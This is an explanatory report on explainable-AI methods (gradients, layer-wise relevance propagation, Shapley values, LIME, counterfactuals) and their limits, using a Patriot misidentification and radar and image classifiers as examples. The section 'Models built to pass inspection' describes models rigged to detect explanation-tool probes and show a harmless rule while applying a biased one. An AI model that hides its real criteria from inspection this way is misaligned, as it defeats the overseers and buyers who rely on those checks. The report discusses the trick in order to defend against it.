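An expert who sets a threshold by hand can at least be asked why they chose it. MYCIN generally treated a condition with a certainty of 0.2 or less as unsupported. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter by its developers, explains that they added this cut-off "for pragmatic reasons". Without it, the program would have followed up very weak evidence and asked doctors many pointless questions. The developers considered letting individual rules change the value, but never did.

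This is a reasonable justification for a cut-off that saves doctors' time, but it gives no medical reason for choosing 0.2. The cut-off also had side effects. Two independent rules that each support a conclusion with a certainty of 0.1 give a combined certainty of 0.19, which the program ignores, but a third such rule raises it to 0.27, which the program counts. Teaching notes from UT Austin on a later system built from MYCIN say that the cut-off can keep several weak pieces of evidence from adding up, but that this does not seem to be a problem in practice.

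A more serious fault came from how the cut-off interacted with another formula. MYCIN originally calculated certainty by subtracting the evidence against a conclusion from the evidence for it. Eight or nine supporting rules could produce a certainty of 0.999, but a single opposing rule with a strength of 0.8 would reduce it to 0.199, just below the cut-off of 0.2, and the program would drop a conclusion that nearly all the evidence supported. The developers changed the formula so that the same evidence gave 0.99, and left the cut-off unchanged. An investigator who examined only the cut-off would probably have missed the fault.

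The missile criteria in the Patriot system that shot down the RAF Tornado in 2003 were also programmed in, not chosen by the crew. The Board of Inquiry thought these criteria were too broad for the threat from Iraq, but the Ministry of Defence summary doesn't give their numerical values. The Tornado was following the published speed and height procedures for returning to its base, and was at 17,938 feet (about 5.5 km) when the Patriot missile hit it. The Patriot crew's radar showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.

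Broad criteria make the system less likely to miss an unfamiliar missile, but they also cause more false alarms. The balance depends on the base rate. In a campaign with some 41,000 coalition sorties, if one flight in 1,000 had an unnoticed transponder fault (an invented rate), there would be about 41 silent friendly flights. The system would have to rely mostly on the flight profile to distinguish those aircraft from missiles. The battery in Kuwait also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. It could check only the encrypted Mode 4, to which the Tornado did not reply. Silence was therefore weaker evidence of a missile than it would have been if the battery had been able to check both modes.

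The Board listed the criteria among eight contributory factors. Another was the rules of engagement, which it thought were not robust enough to prevent the crew from firing at a friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, named both the "wide classification criteria" and the rules of engagement in a statement to Parliament. American investigators attributed the misidentification to the transponder failure and found that the crew had followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). These findings are compatible. Criteria that broad might have been reasonable for deciding which tracks a crew should look at more closely, but they were much harder to defend as grounds for firing within about a minute, when the crew had no wider picture of the airspace.

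The Board's preference for tighter criteria was also a judgement, made after the accident. If Iraq had secretly acquired an unfamiliar missile, tighter criteria might have missed it. The summary contains no estimate of that risk, so a reader can't check how much tighter the criteria should have been.

### A record that others could check

A defensible record of a split threshold would have to show how much of the value came from the data and how much from a convention or someone's judgement. For the invented speed rule, it might look like this:

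| Item | Entry for 245 m/s |
|---|---|
| Training data | Six identified tracks, all at low altitude |
| Tracks that fix the value | Aircraft at 240, missile at 250 |
| Values that fit equally well | Anything between 240 and 250 |
| Range when one track is left out | 230 to 265 |
| Physical or intelligence grounds | None |
| Conditions without data | Any object at 4 km |

An officer who saw this would have good reason not to rely on the rule for the disputed track, above all because the line for physical grounds is empty. If reliable intelligence showed that the enemy's missiles can't fly slower than 250 m/s and that no friendly aircraft in the area can exceed 240, the threshold would be well supported even without the six tracks.

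The record for a decision threshold should state what action follows an alarm, the relative harm assigned to false alarms and missed threats, and who approved that weighting. It should also include the assumed base rate with its source, and the results of calibration tests run in conditions like those of the planned operation. A new radar, theatre of war or enemy weapon should trigger a review. Bläsius and Siekmann say that programmers can't foresee how their choice of features and priorities will affect particular alarms, which is a reason to record near misses and false alarms in service as well.

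Frohnapfel and colleagues propose that suppliers of high-risk civil systems keep a small number of alternative models and show users how much the models disagree about each case. They have in mind the EU's AI Act, which does not cover systems used only for military purposes, but an armed force could still adopt the practice. The alternatives should come from varied training data as well as varied settings. When Frohnapfel and colleagues trained 10,000 trees on one fixed sample, they badly underestimated the conflict between models, while 200 trees trained on resampled data came much closer to the true figure. Even so, a low conflict ratio may only mean that nobody trained the model that would have disagreed.

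## What do explanation tools compute, and what have they found?

Engineers can write a short record for the 245 m/s rule because it contains a single number. A neural network may contain millions of numbers, so they use separate programs to work out why it gave a particular output. An account that such a program produces after the network has been trained is called a *post-hoc explanation*. Many of these programs compute an *attribution*, a number for each feature that measures its share in the output. Others fit a simpler model, or search for a small change to the input that would have led to a different answer. The invented two-unit network is small enough to try all these methods on by hand. It gave the disputed track, at 260 m/s and 4 km, a score of 0.6, and any score above zero means "threat".

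### Gradients and heatmaps

A gradient measures how quickly the score changes as one input changes slightly. Near the disputed track, each extra 10 m/s of speed raises the score by 0.4, and each extra 100 metres of altitude lowers it by 0.25. These rates hold only nearby; below 200 m/s at the same altitude, the first hidden unit is zero, and an extra 10 m/s adds only 0.1.

For an image, the program computes a gradient for every pixel and shows large values in bright colours, producing a *heatmap*. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, object that a gradient describes how the output would vary, not what produced it. Their example is a network trained to play Breakout, a video game in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall. The gradient heatmap was brighter around the ball than on it, because a ball in those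 positions would have changed the network's output most. The heatmap did not highlight the tunnel that the network had learned to dig through the wall.

Lapuschkin and colleagues prefer *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which divides the score itself among the inputs. It starts at the output and passes the score back through the layers, giving each unit a share in proportion to its contribution. The disputed track's 0.6 consists of 1.8 from the first hidden unit, −1.4 from the second and the constant of 0.2. The first unit subtracted the altitude from twice the speed. Twice the speed is 5.2 and the altitude is 4, so the unit's 1.8 splits in the same proportion, into 7.8 for speed and −6 for altitude. The second unit's −1.4 splits into 2.6 for speed and −4 for altitude. Speed therefore gets 10.4 and altitude gets −10, which add up to 0.6 with the constant. There are several rules for splitting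 the score, and they give different shares.

Two other kinds of heatmap appear in the military examples below. Grad-CAM applies gradients to the patterns in a late layer of an image network rather than to the pixels, so its map is coarser. RISE, which doesn't need access to the network's weights, covers the image with many random masks, records the score each time, and colours a pixel brightly if the score tended to be high when that pixel was visible.

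### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. In an explanation, the features are the players and the score is the winnings. The program adds the features one at a time, notes how much each one changes the score, and averages the changes over every possible order. Features that it hasn't added yet still need some value, which it takes from a comparison case called the *baseline*. For n features, the share of feature i is:

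φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The score v(S) is the model's output when the values of the features in S come from the real case and the rest come from the baseline.

With two features, the program needs only four scores. The table gives them for two invented baselines, an airliner (200 m/s, 10 km) and a light aircraft (150 m/s, 3 km).

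| Speed taken from | Altitude taken from | Score with airliner as baseline | Score with light aircraft as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | −7.8 | −1.3 |
| Disputed track | Baseline | −7.2 | 3.1 |
| Baseline | Disputed track | −1.8 | −2.3 |
| Disputed track | Disputed track | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Against the airliner, speed adds 0.6 to the score if it comes first (from −7.8 to −7.2) and 2.4 if it comes second (from −1.8 to 0.6), so its share is the average, +1.5. Altitude's share is the average of 6.0 and 7.8, or +6.9. The two shares add up to 8.4, the difference between the track's score and the airliner's. Against the light aircraft, the same calculation gives +3.65 for speed and −1.75 for altitude, which add up to 1.9.

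Both results are correct, but they compare the track with different baselines. The track scores higher than the airliner mainly because it is 6 km lower. It scores higher than the light aircraft because it is much faster, although being 1 km higher reduces its threat score. An officer who saw only a bar for altitude, without the baseline, could not tell whether the network had treated 4 km as low or high.

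The order matters because speed and altitude interact. Compared with the airliner, changing only the speed adds 0.6 and changing only the altitude adds 6.0, but changing both adds 8.4, which is 1.8 more than the sum of the separate effects. The Shapley value gives each feature half of this extra 1.8. The equal split is a convention, and nothing in the network corresponds to it.

The number of scores doubles with each added feature. The 18 cues that US Navy personnel use to rank air threats would require 262,144 scores for one track, which a computer can calculate. Calculating every score for an image with 16,384 pixels is impossible, so programs calculate a sample of the scores or treat whole regions of the image as single features.

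### Simpler models as stand-ins

A *surrogate model* is a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced LIME, which fits a surrogate around a single case and works with any classifier. LIME makes many altered copies of the case, runs the complex model on each, and fits a readable surrogate to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The surrogate is usually a weighted sum, and its weights serve as the explanation.

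If the program alters the disputed track only very slightly, the fitted weights match the gradient, so 10 m/s is worth 0.4. Larger alterations give a different answer. Suppose the program holds the altitude at 4 km, tries speeds of 100, 180, 260, 340 and 420 m/s, and weights them equally. In the best straight-line fit, 10 m/s is then worth about 0.31, and the score at 260 m/s is 1.28, about twice the true figure. The user therefore has to know how large a neighbourhood the program covered.

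Individual explanations don't show how a model behaves overall, so *Why Should I Trust You?* adds a procedure for choosing a small set of cases that together represent the model. It reports that people without expertise could use LIME's explanations to pick which of two classifiers would do better in the real world, and to improve a poor text classifier by changing its features.

Other surrogates, such as a decision tree trained on a network's outputs, imitate the whole model. Their measured fidelity depends heavily on the test cases. At 4 km, the two-unit network classifies everything above 245 m/s as a threat. The simple speed rule happens to have the same threshold, so it would be a perfect surrogate for tracks at that altitude. If the six known tracks flew at 1 km, the rule would agree with the network on only the three missiles, because the network would also classify the three aircraft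 as threats.

### Counterfactuals

A *counterfactual* is an input close to the real one that would have produced a different output. For example, if the disputed track had flown 15 m/s slower, at 245 m/s, or 240 metres higher, at 4.24 km, its score would have been zero and the network would not have classified it as a threat. A sufficient reason instead states what would have kept the output the same.

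An operator can compare these figures with the accuracy of the radar. If the speed measurement could be wrong by 20 m/s, the label might depend on a measurement error. But whether 15 m/s is a smaller change than 240 metres depends on how the designer compares speed with altitude. If 100 m/s counts as much as 1 km, the smallest change is a combination, about 11 m/s slower and 67 metres higher. The program also has to be restricted to changes that are possible, or it may suggest an aircraft that could not be built.

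A counterfactual for an image is an edited version of that image. Researchers can remove an object or paste one in and see whether the model's label changes, which has proved a good way to check a heatmap.

### From a network to a tree

Most surrogates are fitted to a model's outputs. Seidel and Borghoff (2025), in *Deriving equivalent symbol-based decision models from feedforward neural networks*, build a tree from the values inside the network instead. Seidel works for KNDS Deutschland, which makes tanks, and Borghoff for the University of the Bundeswehr in Munich. Their method deals with feedforward networks, in which values pass from one layer to the next without loops. It has six steps:

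1. The program reads in the trained network and rewrites it as plain layers of units. It estimates the highest and lowest value each unit can reach and drops connections that could never matter.
2. It runs one input through the network and records the value of every unit.
3. It works backwards from the output. A unit in the last hidden layer stays if the weighted value it passes on is at least a set share of everything the next unit receives, and also exceeds a fixed minimum.
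4. Each remaining unit becomes a step on a decision path. The step lists the input values that contributed enough to that unit, according to the same two tests.
5. If the network has more hidden layers, the program replaces each step with a path of its own, made from units in the layer before. It repeats this back to the first hidden layer.
6. After doing the same for all the other inputs it has received, it merges the paths into one tree.

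In the two-unit network, the disputed track's hidden units pass on 1.8 and −1.4. Both are larger in magnitude than the total of 0.6, so both units stay in the path. Speed and altitude also contribute enough to each unit to be kept. The path therefore has two steps, each listing "speed 260, altitude 4". This is true but less informative than the original sums, because it doesn't show that altitude counted against a threat. It also doesn't give a threshold, such as 245 m/s, that could be used to classify the next track.

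Seidel and Borghoff's example sorts landscapes by categories such as warm or cool and flat or steep, which suit a decision tree much better than exact speeds do. A track at 261 m/s would be a new value unless someone first divided the speeds into ranges.

The prototype can read networks with fully connected layers, convolutions in up to three dimensions, and max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value from each small area. It does not handle transformers, the design behind current language models, or networks with loops. The resulting tree covers only the inputs that someone has fed in, and the third step discards small contributions, although Seidel and Borghoff call the tree equivalent to the network. A slider controls how much the program discards, and they report that a higher setting gives clearer paths but lower accuracy.

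Seidel and Borghoff don't report the size of any tree extracted from a realistic network or how often a tree agreed with its network, and they leave measurements of fidelity to future work. So there is no evidence that the trees are small enough to read, and some reason to doubt it, because every step expands into further steps. If ten units in each of three hidden layers were relevant, and each contributed to all ten in the next layer, the path for a single input would have 1,000 steps at its most detailed level. Seidel and Borghoff also expect that large networks will need pruning or approximation.

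### The horse and the copyright tag

Explanation tools have found real faults. The best-documented case involves PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used to compare image classifiers. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined two classifiers trained on images from the PASCAL VOC series. One was a neural network, and the other summarised patches of each photograph as a long list of numbers, called a Fisher vector, which it passed to a support-vector machine with a straight boundary.

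The network and the support-vector machine were almost equally good at recognising horses. Their average precision, a measure of how well a classifier ranks pictures of horses above other pictures, was 81.6% and 80.5% respectively. But their heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation were very different. The network's heatmap highlighted the horse and its rider, while for some pictures the support-vector machine's was brightest in the lower left corner, where there was a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had one. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that the pictures came from the photo-sharing website Flickr, and that the horse photographs very often carried a watermark.

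Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. When they removed the tag from a photograph of a horse, the support-vector machine no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the support-vector machine classified the car as a horse. These edits are much stronger evidence than the heatmap alone, because they show that the tag could change the support-vector machine's classification.

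The tag is a *spurious cue*, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to that answer. Researchers call a model that relies on such cues a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic around 1900 but was watching its trainer's reactions. The support-vector machine also used other spurious cues. It recognised boats largely by the water at the bottom of the picture, and it classified a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane.

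Looking at heatmaps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also wrote a program that sorts them into groups with similar patterns. For the support-vector machine's horse pictures, it found four groups:

- horses with riders
- tags in upright pictures
- tags in wide pictures
- hurdles and other riding equipment

The program then found a fault in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they inspected its heatmaps by eye. Engineers had padded the photographs to make them square by repeating the edge pixels. In aeroplane pictures this usually added strips of plain blue, and the network had learned to use them. Changing the padding strongly affected its output.

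Nobody had reported the copyright tags for almost a decade. Lapuschkin and colleagues go too far in taking this as clear evidence that analysing a model by observing its behaviour does not work. Blanking out the horses and testing the classifier on what was left would probably also have exposed the tags, but somebody would have needed a reason to try it, which the heatmap provided. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a single test image can be enough to reveal such a fault.

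### Clutter around the vehicle

In radar images, *clutter* is the reflection from the ground and its vegetation. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses Shapley values to measure how much clutter contributes to the recognition of military vehicles. The researchers, from China's National University of Defense Technology, studied eight networks trained on MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of ten vehicle types.

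They divided each image into the vehicle, its radar shadow and the clutter, and treated each region as one feature, which requires only eight scores per image. They used faint random noise as the baseline instead of black, because the shadow is already dark and blacking it out would change very little. They converted the Shapley values into percentages because the networks' scores are on different scales. The table shows the results for four of the networks.

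| Network | Clutter | Vehicle | Shadow | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM-CNN | 27% | 53% | 20% | 97.2% |
| A-ConvNet | 36% | 45% | 20% | 95.7% |
| ResNet50 | 38% | 36% | 26% | 98.0% |
| ConvNeXtTiny | 50% | 27% | 23% | 98.2% |

Of the eight networks, AM-CNN had the smallest share for ground clutter and ConvNeXtTiny the largest. In four networks, clutter had a larger share than the vehicle. ConvNeXtTiny also had the highest test accuracy, so choosing a network by accuracy would have meant picking the one that relied most on clutter. In A-ConvNet, the vehicle had a negative share for the four vehicle types that were faintest compared with their surroundings, which means that replacing those vehicles with noise would have made the right answer more likely.

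Li and colleagues also looked for the cause and found that the contrast between vehicle and clutter differed between vehicle types but was similar in each type's training and test images, so a network could use it to identify the vehicle. When they adjusted the brightness of the clutter so that the contrast varied at random within the same narrow range for every type, the clutter's share fell. Networks with many weights still used the clutter, probably because its texture had not changed. As with the copyright tag, we learn more from changing the images than from the percentages, which depend on the choice of baseline.

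Researchers had known about this fault since 2004, so the tools did not discover it. The tools add an estimate of the fault for a particular network, and sometimes for a particular type of vehicle. Shaya summarises a 2018 study by Heiligers and Huizing, who applied Grad-CAM to a network with 97.6% accuracy and found that it relied on clutter for six of the ten vehicle types.

Shaya's own masking experiments extend the finding to newer data. On ATRNet-STAR, which covers 40 civilian vehicle types, a network trained only on the background identified the right vehicle 63.3% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing. The mask's position might have revealed something about the vehicle, so Shaya trained another network on the mask's outline alone, and it was only 5.2% accurate. In the change-of-scene experiment, a background-only network was 75.6% accurate on familiar scenes and 6.9% accurate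 on new ones.

Shaya also tested SARATR-X, a network that other researchers had first trained on about 180,000 radar images. With the vehicle removed from the image, SARATR-X was better at naming it than a network first trained on ordinary photographs, at 79.2% against 73.3% on MSTAR and 67.5% against 63.3% on ATRNet-STAR. One might have expected the radar training to make it pay more attention to vehicles instead. On complete images the two networks were about equal, so the usual test would not have shown the difference. Shaya suggests that the earlier training taught SARATR-X a great deal about the texture of terrain, but has not tested this.

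These controls require only two extra training runs per experiment, but they test new networks trained on masked images. An attribution is still useful for a network that is already trained.

### Did a network once learn the weather instead of tanks?

A much older story illustrates the same point. In the usual version, the US Army trained a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. It classified every test photograph correctly but failed on new ones. Someone then noticed that the pictures with tanks all came from cloudy days and those without tanks from sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

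The story has circulated since at least the early 1990s, and versions differ on details such as which pictures were sunny. There is no known published experiment behind it with checkable data or results. It is best treated as a legend, though it may have begun with a real project. Even if it were true, it would not be a success for explanation tools, because the failure on new photographs exposed the fault. MSTAR is a better example because it involves real military vehicles and anyone can repeat the experiments.

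Better-documented stories can change when they are retold, too. Lapuschkin and colleagues mention a model that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture. In *Decoding the “Black Box” of AI to Tackle National Security Concerns* (2021), from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, the huskies were indoors and the wolves outdoors. The laboratory uses the story to explain its own work on detecting nuclear explosions, where real examples are scarce. Its researchers use explanation tools to check that a network relies on the signal and not on the background. The article gives no results from these checks.

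### A display for a submarine officer

In *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), the sensor maker HENSOLDT and the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB show how heatmaps might appear in a military system. One of their three scenarios is set on a submarine whose mast camera scans the surface in all directions.

The software detects three vessels and classifies two as civilian. It can't determine whether the third is civilian or military, so it displays a warning. The officer clicks a button to analyse the vessel, and the software records the click for later review. Two heatmaps appear, one for each possible label. A panel beside them shows the vessel's distance, course and speed, along with the risk of collision if it is a fishing boat and the predicted attack if it is a warship.

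The heatmap for "military" highlights the front of the vessel. The officer zooms in, recognises a harpoon for hunting whales and concludes that this is a fishing boat. The submarine dives to avoid a collision.

HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB tested part of this on a real photograph of a whaling ship, chosen for the purpose. They trained a classifier on the most common vessel types in a database from Jane's, a publisher of military reference works. For this photograph, the classifier gave its highest score, 28%, to "training ship", which they count as a civilian type, followed by 20% for "patrol boat". RISE heatmaps highlighted the harpoon for the military label and the rigging for the civilian one. This shows that existing methods can produce such heatmaps for at least one suitable photograph.

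The officer's part of the scenario is invented. The screens are schematic drawings, and the description of the display reports no user tests. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB write that the operator can use the heatmaps to "confidently resolve the situation", but they don't compare officers who have the heatmaps with officers who have only the warning and the zoom. In their scenario, the officer recognises the harpoon in the enlarged picture, so the heatmap helped by indicating where to look.

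The heatmaps also appear only after the low-confidence warning. If the classifier had given "patrol boat" a score of 95%, this officer would have seen no warning and might never have opened them. This is a realistic worry because, in Shaya's results, a radar network with gaps in its training data often output the label of a wrong but familiar vehicle instead of indicating uncertainty.

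## What can explanation tools not establish?

When heatmaps highlighted a copyright tag on photographs of horses, Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the pictures and confirmed that the classifier was relying on the tag. An engineer who has only a heatmap can't be nearly as sure what a model relies on, because some tools produce convincing heatmaps even for networks that have learned nothing.

### Heatmaps of an untrained network

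Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested heatmaps by computing one for a trained image network, replacing the learned weights with random numbers, and computing the heatmap again. They randomised the weights in steps, from the output back to the input. A network with random weights can't recognise anything, so a heatmap that stays the same can't depend on what the network learned.

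Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their heatmaps changed a great deal when the network's weights were randomised. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its heatmaps hardly changed even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces the outlines in a picture without using a neural network. This can seriously mislead anyone who judges heatmaps by eye, since a neatly outlined tank looks like evidence that the network recognised the tank.

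For integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline to the real image, the result depended on how the researchers compared the heatmaps. A bird was still visible after randomisation, but the correlation with the original heatmap fell to about zero when they considered whether each pixel counted for or against the label.

Critics accept the principle behind the test but dispute some of its results. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) points out that if a picture contains a single object in the middle, the heatmaps of a trained and an untrained network may both highlight it, and the trained network's heatmap may still be correct. In one task designed to avoid this problem, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation now passed the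 test, because it highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the untrained ones.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that a tool could get an excellent score on the randomisation test by producing pure noise, because two patterns of noise never resemble each other. They also argue that a faithful heatmap should partly survive if only the layers near the output are random. For example, if the earlier layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can, whatever its weights. In their own test, they blurred the regions each tool marked as important and measured how much the network's output changed. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did much better than the plain gradient, the reverse of their ranking in the randomisation test.

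The test is still in use. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it as a measure of fidelity, and two papers from 2026 got opposite results with it:

- *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that the heatmaps of a method called SplitLRP were almost identical before and after randomisation, with a rank correlation of about 1. But this experiment randomised only the last three layers, so Binder and colleagues' objection applies.
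- *GNN-VIEW* (2026) randomised all the weights of a weather model at once. The heatmaps from integrated gradients for the trained model differed more from those of the randomised models than the randomised models' heatmaps differed from each other.

The test result therefore applies to one tool on one kind of model. An armed force that wants heatmaps for a radar classifier would have to run the test on that classifier, and a pass would rule out only the worst kind of failure.

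### The same heatmap for a dog and a flute

A heatmap may depend on the network's weights and still explain very little. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) reproduces two heatmaps of the same photograph of a dog. One shows the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. The heatmaps show which part of the picture the network used, but not how the network used it. Rudin objects to the habit of publishing only the heatmap for the correct label, because readers then can't notice the problem.

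This fault is easy to check for by comparing the heatmaps for different labels. The submarine display that HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB proposed has one heatmap for each possible label, and in their test on a real photograph the two heatmaps differed. A buyer could ask for the same comparison on a few hundred images, including some with labels that make no sense.

Rudin objects more broadly that a surrogate model can match the original model's outputs while using completely different features. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race mattered in the simple model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal record are correlated with race in the data, so the simple model might have used race to match the scores even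 if COMPAS used only age and criminal record.

The same thing could happen with air tracks. Suppose all the fast tracks in a test set were silent and all the slow ones replied to the transponder signal. The rule "silent means threat" might then match the invented two-unit network's output on every track, although the network has no input for the transponder. A crew that trusted this surrogate rule would think a transponder reply could clear the disputed track.

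Rudin's conclusion that explanations of complex models "must be wrong", since a completely faithful one would be the model itself, applies to a surrogate meant to replace the whole model but not to every explanation of a single output. In the toy decision tree, "closing" was an exact sufficient reason for the disputed track's label, and it was much shorter than the tree.

### When the tools disagree

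Engineers often run several tools on the same output. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one tool, and 21 had often received conflicting explanations. One described a refused loan where a bankruptcy appeared as a factor for the refusal in one tool's explanation and against it in another's.

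Krishna and colleagues then compared six tools, including LIME and KernelSHAP, on four datasets. KernelSHAP belongs to SHAP, a popular family of programs for estimating Shapley values. The table gives some of the results. A rank correlation of 1 means two tools put the features in the same order, 0 means the orders are unrelated, and −1 means one order is the reverse of the other.

| Data | What the researchers compared | Result |
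|---|---|---|
| Seven facts about each defendant | Rank correlation for 15 pairs of tools | Negative for multiple defendants in 10 pairs |
| Sentences from news articles | Share of the top 11 words with the same rank | Below 0.1 for most pairs |
| Photographs divided into regions | Rank correlation of LIME and KernelSHAP | 0.90 |
| Photographs as single pixels | Rank correlation of integrated gradients and SmoothGrad | 0.001 |

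SmoothGrad averages the gradients over several noisy copies of the image. The good result for photographs divided into regions shows that two tools can agree, at least when they work in similar ways on the same few features. But some of the results that show less disagreement make the tools look more consistent than they are. For the defendants, Krishna and colleagues also counted how many of the top five features two tools shared, but there were only seven features, so any two sets of five must share at least three.

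People had no good way to settle these conflicts. In 86% of the answers to a separate survey, respondents either described an arbitrary rule of thumb, such as using a favourite tool, or said they did not know what to do.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that the tools give different explanations largely because they compute different quantities. The designer of a tool has to decide what it means for a feature to be absent, which baseline to use, and how far from the real case to look. This is why the disputed track's altitude counted as evidence of a threat when the baseline was an airliner, and as evidence against one when it was a light aircraft. Sarpong and Commey think it usually makes no sense to ask which explanation is right, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the choices behind each one. But if an officer asks whether the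 label would change at 5 km, there is a right answer, and an explanation that implies a different one is misleading.

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared LIME and SHAP on models of credit risk. The tools shared eight of their top ten features but ranked them differently, and LIME's most important feature was only eleventh for SHAP. So it may be fairly safe to rely on such tools for a list of the main features, but it isn't safe to rely on them to identify the most important one.

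*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested the effect of replacing exact measurements with ranges, such as giving an explanation tool "fast" instead of 260 m/s. The model's label changed in at most 5.8% of cases, but under some conditions up to 94% of cases kept the same label and had a large change in their SHAP values. Most of the change was in the size of the values, not in which feature mattered most. With five or more ranges, LIME's explanations changed no more than they did between two runs on the same data. Rerunning LIME could therefore change the explanation a crew sees.

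*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation tools agree about them. This may produce models that are easier to explain, but once engineers train for agreement, it is no longer independent evidence that an explanation is faithful.

### Models built to pass inspection

A builder who wants to mislead people can also design a model to defeat explanation tools. Krishna and colleagues cite work by Slack and colleagues, who built such a model to defeat LIME and SHAP. Both tools run a model on altered copies of a case, which often look unlike real data. The model used a biased rule for real cases and a harmless rule for inputs that looked like altered copies, so the tools reported the harmless rule's features as the important ones.

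A supplier could use this trick to hide a criterion that the buyer had forbidden. The same weakness can also cause unintentional errors. If a tool combines the speed of a fighter with the altitude and size of a hovering helicopter, it tests the model on an object that doesn't exist. A network's output for such an input may be almost anything, yet it affects the explanation of a real track.

One remedy is a form of the Shapley value, described by Sarpong and Commey, that uses only realistic combinations of features. It requires a good estimate of which values occur together, which is hard to make when there are many features. Their survey also lists deliberate manipulation among the known failures of attribution tools, including changes to a model that can produce almost any heatmap while barely affecting the model's outputs. A reporting checklist helps honest engineers interpret each other's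 results, but a dishonest supplier can fill it in correctly for a rigged model. Buyers can protect themselves better by testing the model on real recordings that the supplier has never seen and by insisting on access to its weights and training data.

### What the proofs rule out

Some limits are mathematical. Bilodeau and colleagues proved theorems about attribution methods that are complete and linear, as SHAP and integrated gradients are in their standard forms. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and its output for the baseline. It is linear if, when a model is the sum of two simpler models, its attributions are the sums of theirs. The theorems also assume that the model is flexible enough to change its behaviour near one case without changing it everywhere, as most neural networks are. Under these assumptions, the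 attributions may be no better than random guessing for working out how the output would respond to a small change in a feature. Sarpong and Commey cite this result and summarise it more broadly, as showing that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at the same time.

In the simplest case, the reason follows from completeness alone. Suppose two invented models use only speed, and the baseline is an aircraft at 200 m/s. In both models, a score above zero means "threat".

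| Speed (m/s) | Score in model A | Score in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 200 (baseline) | −5 | −5 |
| 250 | 0 | 0 |
| 255 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 260 (disputed track) | 1 | 1 |
| 270 | 2 | −1 |

Speed is the only feature, so completeness requires its attribution to equal the whole difference between 1 and −5, which is +6 for both models. But if the object accelerated to 270 m/s, model A would indicate a threat more strongly, while model B would no longer indicate one. The attribution is therefore not enough to tell the two models apart. The support-vector machine with a Gaussian kernel behaved similarly to model B when it classified very fast objects as aircraft, so model B is less contrived than it may look.

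Despite the proof, attributions work well for models known to be simple, such as a plain weighted sum. A user with a specific question can also easily avoid the theorem's limits by testing the model directly, for example by running it at 270 m/s and checking the output. Without such a test, it is a mistake to treat a general-purpose attribution as the answer.

Huang and Marques-Silva proved that Shapley values can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones. A feature is relevant here if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason for the output. The invented system below rates threats from 1 to 7 and is small enough to check by hand.

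| Object | Rating |
|---|---|
| Closing, silent | 4 |
| Closing, replying | 4 |
| Not closing, silent | 5 |
| Not closing, replying | 1 |

The disputed track is closing and silent, so it is rated 4. Every closing object is rated 4, so "closing" is a sufficient reason for the rating and silence is irrelevant. The Shapley calculation here assumes that all four combinations of the two features are equally common, and it uses the average rating when a feature is unknown. The average rating is 3.5 for all objects, 4 for closing objects and 4.5 for silent objects.

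Adding "closing" first raises the average from 3.5 to 4, and adding it after "silent" lowers the average from 4.5 to 4. The Shapley value of "closing" is the mean of these changes, +0.5 and −0.5, which is zero. Adding "silent" first raises the average from 3.5 to 4.5, and adding it second leaves the average at 4, so its Shapley value is +0.5. The rating would be the same if the object replied, but an officer who read this explanation would conclude that the course didn't matter and that the whole rating came from the silent transponder.

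The Shapley value correctly divides up the difference between this rating and the average one. It was never meant to find sufficient reasons, which is a fair defence of the formula but not of a display that labels the result "importance". Dividing up a different quantity fixes this example. If the program uses the probability that the rating stays at 4 instead of the average rating, "closing" gets +0.5 and silence gets zero.

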